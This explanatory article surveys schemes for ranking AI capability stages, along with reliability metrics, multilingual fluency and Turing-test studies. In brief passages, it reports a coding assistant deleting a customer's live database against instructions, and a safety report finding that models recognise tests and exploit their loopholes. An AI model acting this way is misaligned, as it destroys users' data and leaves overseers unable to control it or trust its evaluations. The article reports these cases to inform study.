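# Capability milestones of AI systems: language output, tool use, multi-step reasoning, action and embodiment

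## What a capability stage is and what counts as reaching it

Accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) often divide its progress into stages. In a common version, systems first produce language, then use other software as tools, then reason through problems that take several steps, then carry out tasks that last for hours or days, and finally act in the physical world through a robot's body. A capability stage is a kind of task used in such a scheme to mark progress. Researchers use these schemes to compare systems and to judge which risks a new system brings.

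People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether AI has reached a stage, because "reached" has no settled meaning. One engineer may count a single success in a laboratory, while another may wait until the system works nearly every time or until ordinary people use it at home.

### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers train the model to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions. On its own, the model takes in text, and often images, and produces text.

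A model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses again. Wolfe, in *Agent Evaluation*, describes an agent as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. The action is usually a tool call, which is a structured request that the model writes for other software to execute, such as a web search or a purchase. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites an older, broader definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, under which an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, including a robot with no language model.

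The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, so the score reflects both.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In Anthropic's guide, a trial is one attempt at a task, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The guide gives the example of an agent that finishes with the words "Your flight has been booked". To find out whether the agent succeeded, a careful tester checks whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

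### One errand in five stages

Suppose a guest is coming on Saturday and the host wants to serve good coffee.

At the first stage, language output, the host asks a language model for a recipe. The model has to write correct, readable instructions that give the amount of coffee, the grind size and the water temperature, and the host does everything else.

The next task is to buy beans. A system at the tool-use stage sends a request to a shop's ordering software with the product, quantity and address, then reads the confirmation or error that comes back. It succeeds if the shop's records show an order for the right beans.

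Now the host has no paper filters, and the shop cannot deliver any by Saturday. A French press doesn't need them, but it needs a coarser grind, so the order for finely ground beans has to change. The guest also avoids caffeine in the afternoon. Finding a plan that satisfies all these conditions is multi-step reasoning.

Running the whole errand from Monday to Saturday is a long task. The system orders on Monday, sees on Thursday that the parcel is late, buys from a second shop, cancels the first order and stays within the budget. It has to keep track of what it has done and recover from its own mistakes, which can compound over many steps.

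The last stage is brewing the coffee in a kitchen that the system has never encountered. This requires embodiment, the control of a physical body whose sensors and movements affect each other in real time. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar home and brew coffee there. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces the remark to an interview in *PC World* of 19 July 2007. AI researchers turned the prediction into a test. As Ben Goertzel and co-authors restated it in 2012, the system must go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, which includes identifying the machine, learning what its buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet. They offered the test as one possible sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system at least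 as capable as a person at most tasks. Wozniak later invited inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house, according to Assembly Magazine, a manufacturing trade journal.

The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account of a workshop at the University of Tennessee, gives the fullest set of rules. The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment. It must knock or ring, explain why it has come, enter once the householder invites it in, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask her questions, but nobody may physically help it. The proposer guessed that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice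 in different homes.

He argued that the test requires the robot to find the problems as well as solve them. Engineers could load it with a database of every coffee machine on the market, but they could hardly script the hand movements for each machine on each cluttered worktop, so the robot would need some general ability to learn. He also conceded that if coffee were the only goal, it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot, but making coffee that way wouldn't show that the robot could handle an unfamiliar kitchen. The stage is a kind of task, and any single test only approximates it, so a determined team may find a way to pass the test without reaching the stage. In the case of chess, MIRI recounts that Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Machines later beat the best players,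 but those programs could do little else.

### Capability, reliability, autonomy and deployment

A system has a capability if it can do the task at least under good conditions. It is reliable if it succeeds nearly every time, autonomous if it succeeds without help, and deployed if people rely on it in ordinary use. A capsule coffee machine on a timer is reliable, autonomous and deployed in many homes, but it lacks the capability Wozniak had in mind, which is making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A research robot that has done this once with human help, then failed on its next four visits, has the capability but is not reliable, autonomous or deployed.

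Sources differ on where to draw the first line. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test cases. A single success or failure is therefore not enough to judge by, and a failure may come from ambiguous wording or a glitch in reading the answer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that rates AI on five-level scales, counts a level as reached only if systems show most of what the level describes "consistently and reliably". The research robot has not reached the fifth stage by the OECD's rule, but it has by the looser rule. Contradictory verdicts on the same machine may therefore come from different rules rather than an error.

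*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four parts of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means getting the same result when a task is repeated. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change, for instance when the shop's software times out or the host phrases the request differently. Predictability means that an agent's stated confidence should match its accuracy, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means limiting how bad failures are, since scalding a guest is worse than serving weak coffee.

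Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of trials in which the agent succeeds on a task, and average the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, because its behaviour is perfectly repeatable. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. The consistency score is therefore only useful alongside a success rate. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall score, arguing that an average would hide rare catastrophes.

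Autonomy is the property people most often confuse with capability. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they describe five levels by the user's role. In the coffee errand, a host acting as an operator plans everything and asks the agent for a recipe or a price. As a collaborator, the host does half the jobs and can take over the rest at any time. As a consultant, the host gives preferences while the agent plans and acts. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, and an observer watches. The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. An ordering agent that never makes a mistake but must show the host every basket before paying is highly capable but, by design, has little autonomy.

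"Without help" can mean that the agent needs no help or that it asks for none, and a test of one doesn't reliably measure the other. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues propose measuring separately how much involvement the agent asks of its user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for how much autonomy an organisation allows it. Capability informs the level of autonomy allowed but doesn't determine it. For example, an organisation may forbid a competent agent to spend money.

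Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, judge systems by their potential rather than their deployment, because deployment depends on price, law and trust as well as technical ability. Deployment doesn't show that a system is reliable either, since companies sometimes release unreliable ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to.

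### Why one success and an average answer different questions

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the upper bound of what an agent can do from its average performance. To find the upper bound, testers give the agent ample time and money, remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and see whether it can complete the task. One success is enough for this, but measuring average performance requires many tasks and trials.

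A single success is weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. A robot that makes coffee one time in twenty has a 92% chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts, so a team that films them all will very probably record a success. Kapoor and colleagues grant that a one-off success may reveal little about a typical attempt, but they value it as an early warning, because what an agent can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread.

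Two measures from software testing make the difference exact. Anthropic explains pass@k as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. A robot with a 75% success rate has a 98% chance of making coffee at least once in three mornings and a 42% chance of making it on all three. Over ten mornings, the chances are almost 100% and about 6%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can try ten candidate fixes and keep the one that works, while pass^k is the relevant one for the host, who needs the robot to succeed every morning.

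An average success rate can also hide where the failures occur. Suppose two robots both score 75% at serving coffee on a benchmark of a hundred kitchens. The first has a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt in every kitchen. The second always succeeds in seventy-five kitchens and always fails in the other twenty-five, which have gas stoves. Over three mornings, the first robot will serve coffee every day in about 42 of the kitchens and the second in 75, and a household without a gas stove can depend on the second completely. Rabanser and colleagues criticize success rates used on their own because they do not distinguish predictable failure from random failure.

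Benchmark scores can also misrepresent what a system can do. Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores can be too high because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. They argue that scores can also be too low, because an agent able to do the job may fail when it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out software) or an awkward button. The test itself may be broken. Anthropic describes tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic check looked in one particular place. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that even the ranking of two agents can change with the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty or the judge. Averages are still useful, but a gap of a few points between two systems is weak evidence that one has reached a stage and the other has not.

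### Five questions to ask of any claim

1. Who measured it? Accounts of long, realistic trials often come only from the people who ran them, with little independent checking, as Kapoor and colleagues found in their survey of such work. The rule that the householder in the coffee test has no tie to the robot's builders is a modest safeguard of this kind.

2. At what success rate? The figure needs the number of attempts beside it, and preferably the cost, because an agent that succeeds once per thousand dollars of computing differs from one that succeeds once per dollar. It helps to know what the failures looked like. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, most failures of agents are benign and a few are catastrophic.

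3. Were the cases new to the system? Benchmark questions leak into training data, sometimes word for word and sometimes as close paraphrases, and an agent with web access may simply look up a published solution. The physical version of the problem is a robot that has practised in the test kitchen. MIRI gives a case from driving: Google's early driverless cars relied on detailed maps that the company had made in advance, so their success on mapped roads was no evidence about unmapped ones. Researchers call a performance zero-shot when the system had no training on the particular place, object or task in the test.

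4. With what human help? Solving a CAPTCHA for an agent whose planning is under test leaves the result mostly intact. Telling it which shop to use after it has failed at three others does not. Kapoor and colleagues permit help with incidental obstacles and ask testers to record every intervention, because without a record readers cannot tell the agent's work from the person's. With robots the help may be invisible. A person at a distance can steer the machine, a practice known as teleoperation, and a film of the result looks the same as a film of a robot working alone.

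5. Was it a test or ordinary use? A test kitchen has no children underfoot, and its owner does not change her mind halfway through. For language models there is a further difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so good behaviour under examination may not carry over. Ordinary use is only evidence if someone keeps count, though. A shop that has installed an ordering agent and never compares its orders with what customers wanted has deployed the agent without learning its success rate.

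## The main schemes that put AI capabilities in stages

The five stages of the coffee errand follow a loose popular account of AI progress. Companies, researchers and public bodies have written stricter versions that define a stage differently. Some rank different kinds of work, such as conversing and acting, while others rank how well a system does one kind of work. The same system can therefore be at the top of one scheme and in the middle of another, even when people agree on what it can do.

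### Ladders made of different kinds of work

The best-known ladder comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shared five levels with its staff. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the wording of the company's document:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
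4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes a level 2 system more fully, as one that can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools.

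The criterion changes from level to level. Level 1 describes a form of output, and level 2 compares a system with a person. Level 3 requires only that a system take actions, as a thermostat does, and sets no minimum success rate. Level 4 is just as loose, because it requires a system to aid invention, which a search engine can do. Level 5 requires a system to do the work of a whole organisation, but doesn't specify whether that means a bakery or a car maker.

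OpenAI has since measured itself against a different kind of goal, an "automated research intern", and announced on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved it. By OpenAI's definition, the intern carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. The trade news site Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

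An intern of this kind takes actions, so it meets level 3. It may also meet level 4, since research can lead to inventions, but the one-line definition doesn't specify how much help is enough.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses a similar ladder to study employment. It cites the Bloomberg report on OpenAI's levels as one of its sources for the ladder, so the similarity is not independent confirmation. The ladder has four stages. Each stage after the first has two dates: the month when a leading company first released a widely available system of that kind, and the month when people began to use such systems widely at work.

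- Pre-generative machine learning sorts, forecasts and recognises patterns, as a spam filter does. It cannot write coherent text.
- Chatbots (November 2022 and March 2023) write, summarise, translate and draft code. Their reasoning gets worse on chains of more than three or four steps, and they cannot use tools on their own.
- Reasoning models (September 2024 and January 2025) solve problems of ten or more steps and can criticise their own work. A person still has to frame each task and evaluate the result.
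- AI agents (May 2025 and January 2026) plan and carry out work with tools, keep going for hours or days, and correct their own errors. The person becomes a supervisor.

Tool use comes before multi-step reasoning in the coffee errand, and it also comes first in a hierarchy of agentic capabilities that researchers based on agents' failures. OpenAI and Dominski and colleagues instead put reasoning before action. The orders differ partly because "tool use" can mean a single request to a shop's software or a week of independent work with many programs.

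Dominski and colleagues use the stages to build an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do at each stage. They took 19,281 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had a language model split them into 99,157 subtasks. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judged every subtask at every stage. For each task the judgments yield three percentages: *A*, the time AI could save; *B*, the share AI could complete alone to a professional standard; and *C*, the share on which people keep an advantage. The score is

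*E* = [*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)] / 3

If AI could save 60% of the time on a task and complete 40% of it alone, and people kept an advantage on 30%, the score would be (60 + 40 + 70) / 3, or about 57. The mean score across occupations rises from about 12 at the first stage to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The share of tasks that score 50 or more rises from 8% with chatbots to 41% with agents.

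These figures come from language models that read descriptions of AI, not from tests of AI systems on the tasks. The rating instructions also determine part of the result. Under them, anything AI can complete at one stage counts as something it can complete at every later stage, and AI cannot complete physical subtasks at any current stage. Dishwashers and roofers are among the occupations whose exposure rose least, which partly follows from these instructions. The models' ratings differed most on how much agents add. At the agent stage, Anthropic's model gave the highest scores and OpenAI's gave the lowest.

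Nvidia's scheme is the one that ends in the physical world. In keynote speeches in 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a sequence of perception AI, which recognises speech and images; generative AI, which produces them; agentic AI, which plans and acts through software; and physical AI, which runs robots and self-driving cars. Nvidia sells chips for training and running all four kinds, along with simulation software and on-board computers for robots. It therefore has a commercial interest in persuading customers that each kind is arriving and that another will follow. The sequence describes the industry's direction and sets no criteria for judging whether a particular system has reached a stage.

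### Scales of how well a system performs

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions of AGI and then proposed "Levels of AGI", which separate performance (how well a system does things) from generality (how many things it can do).

Performance has five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the skill, so a Competent translation program has to beat half of the people who can translate between the two languages, which is much harder than beating half of all adults.

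Generality is either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, is an Exceptional Narrow AI, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a Superhuman Narrow AI. A general system gets the level that it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI. A September 2025 revision renamed the Virtuoso level Exceptional and kept the 2023 classification.

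None of the levels requires physical work. Morris and colleagues note that most definitions of AGI focus on non-physical tasks and that physical abilities seem to lag behind the others. In their view, the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but a system without it can still be an AGI. They also allow that a system may need a body to learn some kinds of things about the world, in which case embodiment would matter as a route to AGI. They discuss the coffee test and a variant by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which the system must work as a competent cook in any kitchen. They note that the variant differs from other definitions by requiring a robot.

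Autonomy has a separate scale, with six levels that describe the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Two of these labels are easy to confuse with those in other schemes. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that takes on a substantial role only when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user. Morris and colleagues use "agent" for a fully autonomous AI, their top level, while OpenAI uses it for any system that can take actions and places it in the middle of its scale.

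Morris and colleagues think people may prefer a less autonomous system for some purposes even when a more autonomous one is available. They compare this with driving lessons, which may call for a car with no automation long after self-driving cars are common.

The OECD also grades performance, but it gives nine abilities separate grades and never combines them. Each ability has a scale from level 1, for problems AI solved long ago, to level 5, for AI that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. In November 2024 the OECD's experts placed four abilities at level 3: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They placed the other five at level 2: social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, manipulation (handling objects), and robotic intelligence.

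The OECD places a system at a level only if it reliably shows most of what that level describes. Language models only just qualified for level 3 in language because they still invented facts, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went. The level 2 rating for manipulation describes machines such as robotic arms in tightly controlled factories. These arms can handle varied shapes and some clutter if they have no time limit. In robotic intelligence, the most advanced systems were delivery robots and industrial automation, which could not reliably perform multi-step tasks or work with people.

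Each of the nine ratings reflects the best system in its field, and no single system earned them all. Symbolic systems, which apply explicit logical rules to jobs such as planning deliveries, earned the level 2 in problem solving. Language models could take in problems described in everyday words, which is a level 3 trait, but the OECD put them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and found surprising strategies, earned the level 3 in creativity, while language models were typically at level 2.

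Equal numbers on different scales also do not mean equal progress. The OECD explains that all its ratings fall at 2 or 3 because its experts put the steps already achieved at the bottom of each scale and those remaining at the top. Related abilities can appear at different levels. A solution to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts, appears at level 5 of the knowledge scale, while the critical evaluation of knowledge that would help prevent it appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD concedes that it may need to harmonise the scales on this point.

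The coffee errand would involve several of these scales. One of the OECD's examples of level 2 metacognition is an assistant that does a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, replaces unavailable products and asks only when in doubt. This is similar to the host's order for beans. Household tasks in unknown or changing surroundings belong to level 4 of the knowledge scale, and a robot that does varied kitchen work needs level 4 vision. An AI system could manage the shopping at the level the experts saw in 2024 but still be one level short of the vision and knowledge the kitchen requires.

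The ratings are now old. They include an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but not the stronger reasoning models or the agents of 2025, which were planned for the next edition. In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the team behind the scales promised an update for early 2026. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) still uses the beta version of the indicators. Another OECD paper (2026) compares the nine abilities with what each occupation requires, and finds that current AI comes closest to the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work.

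### A profile with no ladder

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI without levels, as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that psychologists built from correlations between scores on different mental tests. The ten abilities it takes from the theory are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

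Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities matter more than the total. GPT-5 did well in mathematics and in reading and writing but scored zero for long-term memory storage, because it did not retain what it learned from one session to the next.

The total score depends on the choice of equal weights. A system gains as many points for better hearing as for better reasoning, although reasoning matters much more for work such as accounting. The list leaves out motor skills, so the score doesn't measure whether a robot can operate a coffee machine.

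### The six schemes compared

| Scheme | What it orders | Must a system pass one level before the next? | Where the body stands | Who assigns the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kinds of work, from conversation to running an organisation | The definitions leave this open | Not mentioned | OpenAI, for its own systems |
| Dominski and colleagues | Generations of AI, from pattern recognition to agents | Yes, because each stage from reasoning models on includes the one before by definition | Outside all four stages | The researchers define the stages; language models rate tasks at each one |
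| Nvidia | Successive kinds of AI, from perception to robots | Suggested by the sequence, with no rule | The last stage | Nvidia's chief executive, for the industry as a whole |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance against skilled adults, for narrow and general systems | Yes, by arithmetic: the 90th percentile is above the 50th | Adds to generality but is not required | The authors, approximately, until a benchmark exists |
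| OECD | Closeness to human ability, on nine separate scales | Not across scales; within one, a system may have traits of several levels | Manipulation and robotic intelligence have their own scales | A group of experts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nothing; ten abilities get separate scores | There are no levels | Left out | The authors, from test results |

Two of the schemes are ordered by definition. A system at the 90th percentile of programmers is also above the 50th, and Dominski and colleagues define an agent as having the abilities of a reasoning model. Neither ordering is evidence about whether real systems must acquire abilities in a particular sequence.

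### Where a coding agent would stand

A hypothetical agent receives a bug report for a large program it has never seen. It reads the code, reproduces the bug, writes a fix, runs the tests and returns a working version four hours later. It performs better than 90% of professional programmers. Because it runs on a general language model, it can also discuss history or draft a letter, though less impressively, but it has no body.

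It belongs to the fourth and highest stage in Dominski and colleagues' scheme. Under OpenAI's wording, it is at level 3 of 5, or level 4 if its corrections count as aid in invention. In Nvidia's sequence, it is agentic AI, the second-to-last stage.

Under Morris and colleagues' scheme, the coding agent's rating depends on which tasks count. It is an Expert Narrow AI at programming but may be only Emerging AGI as a general system, because the general rating covers most cognitive tasks and programming is a small part of them. The scheme rates autonomy separately. Morris and colleagues give a code-generating model as an example of a "consultant", which waits for a person to call on it. The agent would be closer to their "expert" level of autonomy if it led the work and people only gave it guidance.

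The OECD would rate the agent on several separate scales. Going by the judgments of November 2024, a language model would get 3 for language, about 1 for problem solving and 2 for metacognition, and the two robotic scales would not apply. An agent this strong would probably deserve a higher rating for problem solving, but the experts would have to decide that. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it a percentage score, with high marks for mathematics and a low mark for memory if it forgets each project when the session ends.

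Now suppose its owner connects it to a robotic arm, and it learns to make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens. It would enter the last stage of Nvidia's sequence and be rated on the OECD's two robotic scales. Under OpenAI's wording it would stay at level 3, because it could already take actions. Its score from Hendrycks and colleagues would hardly change, and the stages of Dominski and colleagues don't cover the new ability.

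### Levels without agreed tests

When OpenAI's levels became public, Axios objected that AI companies might only be replacing one set of vague terms with another, since "reasoning" could be as hard to define as AGI. Goldman pointed out that AGI, the company's stated goal, appears nowhere on the scale and could arrive at level 4, level 5 or beyond. She also said the company's own judgment deserved scrutiny because, at the time, OpenAI's board decided when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover a system that qualified. She reported a spokesperson's description of the levels but no test for passing them.

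Morris and colleagues accept that their levels need a benchmark but deliberately did not propose one, arguing that the work is too complex and should involve many organisations and disciplines. They say a good benchmark would contain realistic tasks that people value, including open-ended ones that are hard to grade, and testers would keep adding tasks because nobody can list everything a general system might do. Testers could show fairly easily that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but to show that it has reached one, they must decide how many failures to allow. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, and they decline to name a figure. A system that passes 850 of 1,000 tasks would qualify under an 80% rule and fail under a 90% rule.

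They also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. If the programmers have coding assistants, the 90th percentile will rise as the assistants improve, and a system could lose its Expert rating without getting worse.

The OECD answers the same objection with expert judgment. It links its scales to benchmarks where these exist. Its team worked with 30 specialists, and 25 other researchers reviewed the result. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with the ratings and invites them to help revise the scales. Its technical report sets out the methods and responds to early criticism from computer scientists and policymakers. This makes the ratings easier to challenge than OpenAI's, but some of them are based on little evidence. For example, the OECD found no comprehensive benchmark for creativity and relied at that point on examples of particular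 systems' output.

Dominski and colleagues publish their stage descriptions and instructions in full, so other researchers can repeat the ratings. The three models' task scores correlate at 0.87 to 0.91, so the models rank tasks in much the same way. Models that read the same descriptions could agree and still be wrong, so a comparison with what workers do is more informative. Across 141 occupations, the rise in exposure from the first stage to the last correlates at 0.71 with the share of workers who report using generative AI. The correlation is slightly higher, at 0.74, when the rise is measured only up to the reasoning-model stage. The survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026, when agents were only beginning to spread at work, so it offers little evidence about whether agents form a separate stage.

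## Language output

A system reaches the language-output stage when it can answer a written request with suitable text, such as the recipe in the coffee errand. OpenAI's lowest level, for chatbots, requires little more.

"Language" can mean four abilities here: writing fluent text, holding a conversation that passes for human, making true statements, and understanding what one writes. A system may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a French press recipe that calls for finely ground beans may be fluent and sound like something a friend would send, but it is wrong because a French press needs coarse grounds.

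### How a model produces text

Language models work with tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In a step called sampling, software picks one token at random in line with those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

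Suppose the text so far is "For a French press, grind the beans", and the model gives these made-up probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| coarsely | 0.60 |
| finely | 0.25 |
| just | 0.10 |
| to | 0.05 |

Sampling produces "coarsely" six times in ten. If the model then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, the chance of the ending "coarsely." is 0.60 × 0.5, or 0.30. Sampling produces "finely" one time in four. When it does, the model computes what is likely to follow "grind the beans finely", which may be "like table salt", and the rest of the recipe may build on the mistake.

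Developers can make the choice less random by lowering a setting called the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5 it squares them, which raises "coarsely" to 83% and lowers "finely" to 14%. This makes the output more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If the model had given "finely" the highest probability, lowering the temperature would make the wrong word more likely.

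The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, when developers have it predict the next token across a huge body of text and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "How do I make coffee in a French press?", it might add three more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions.

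Instruction training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of requests followed by good replies, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This kind of training can also reduce factual errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

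### Fluency across languages

A model's fluency in a language depends heavily on how much text exists in that language. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports linguistic accuracy for six families of models on a test where guessing scores 50%. In the languages with the most text, the base versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 scored about 99%. In the languages with the least, every model scored between 60% and 69%. Base models did better than versions with further training, especially in languages with little text, so the training that makes a model a better assistant may weaken its grammar.

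Translation into and out of these languages is improving. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, compares models by release date. Average translation scores for low-resource languages, which have little digital text, rose from 0.33 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve.

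Models vary widely around the average. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports translation quality for sequences of languages. On African and South American languages, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model scored 43.7. Gemini scored 91.0 on high-resource languages. For a less-written language, one leading model may therefore be usable while another is nearly useless.

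Models also understand text somewhat less well in languages other than English. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. The average score was 0.077 lower outside English, and the loss was generally larger for languages with fewer digital resources. Even in Portuguese, the score was 0.061 lower, so most of the average loss came with any move away from English. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score in English, 0.489, and the largest loss in other languages.

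### Conversation that passes for human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that Turing's figure of 70% correct identifications after five minutes, which people often mistake for the pass mark, comes from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

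Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each interrogator saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes to decide. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

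Every language model received the instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background such as recent news. Some also received a persona prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose the machine as the human at these rates:

| System | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
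|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In a Turing test where a judge must pick the human from a human and a machine, a machine indistinguishable from a person would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won nearly three-quarters when prompted to adopt a persona, but without that prompt it did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

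The persona prompt may explain part of GPT-4.5's success. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human participants, who won less often than GPT-4.5, might have done as well if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. They also concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human. But they argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with none would fail simply by admitting that it is an AI.

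Another objection is that five minutes is too short. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Over 396 games, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators weren't simply guessing.

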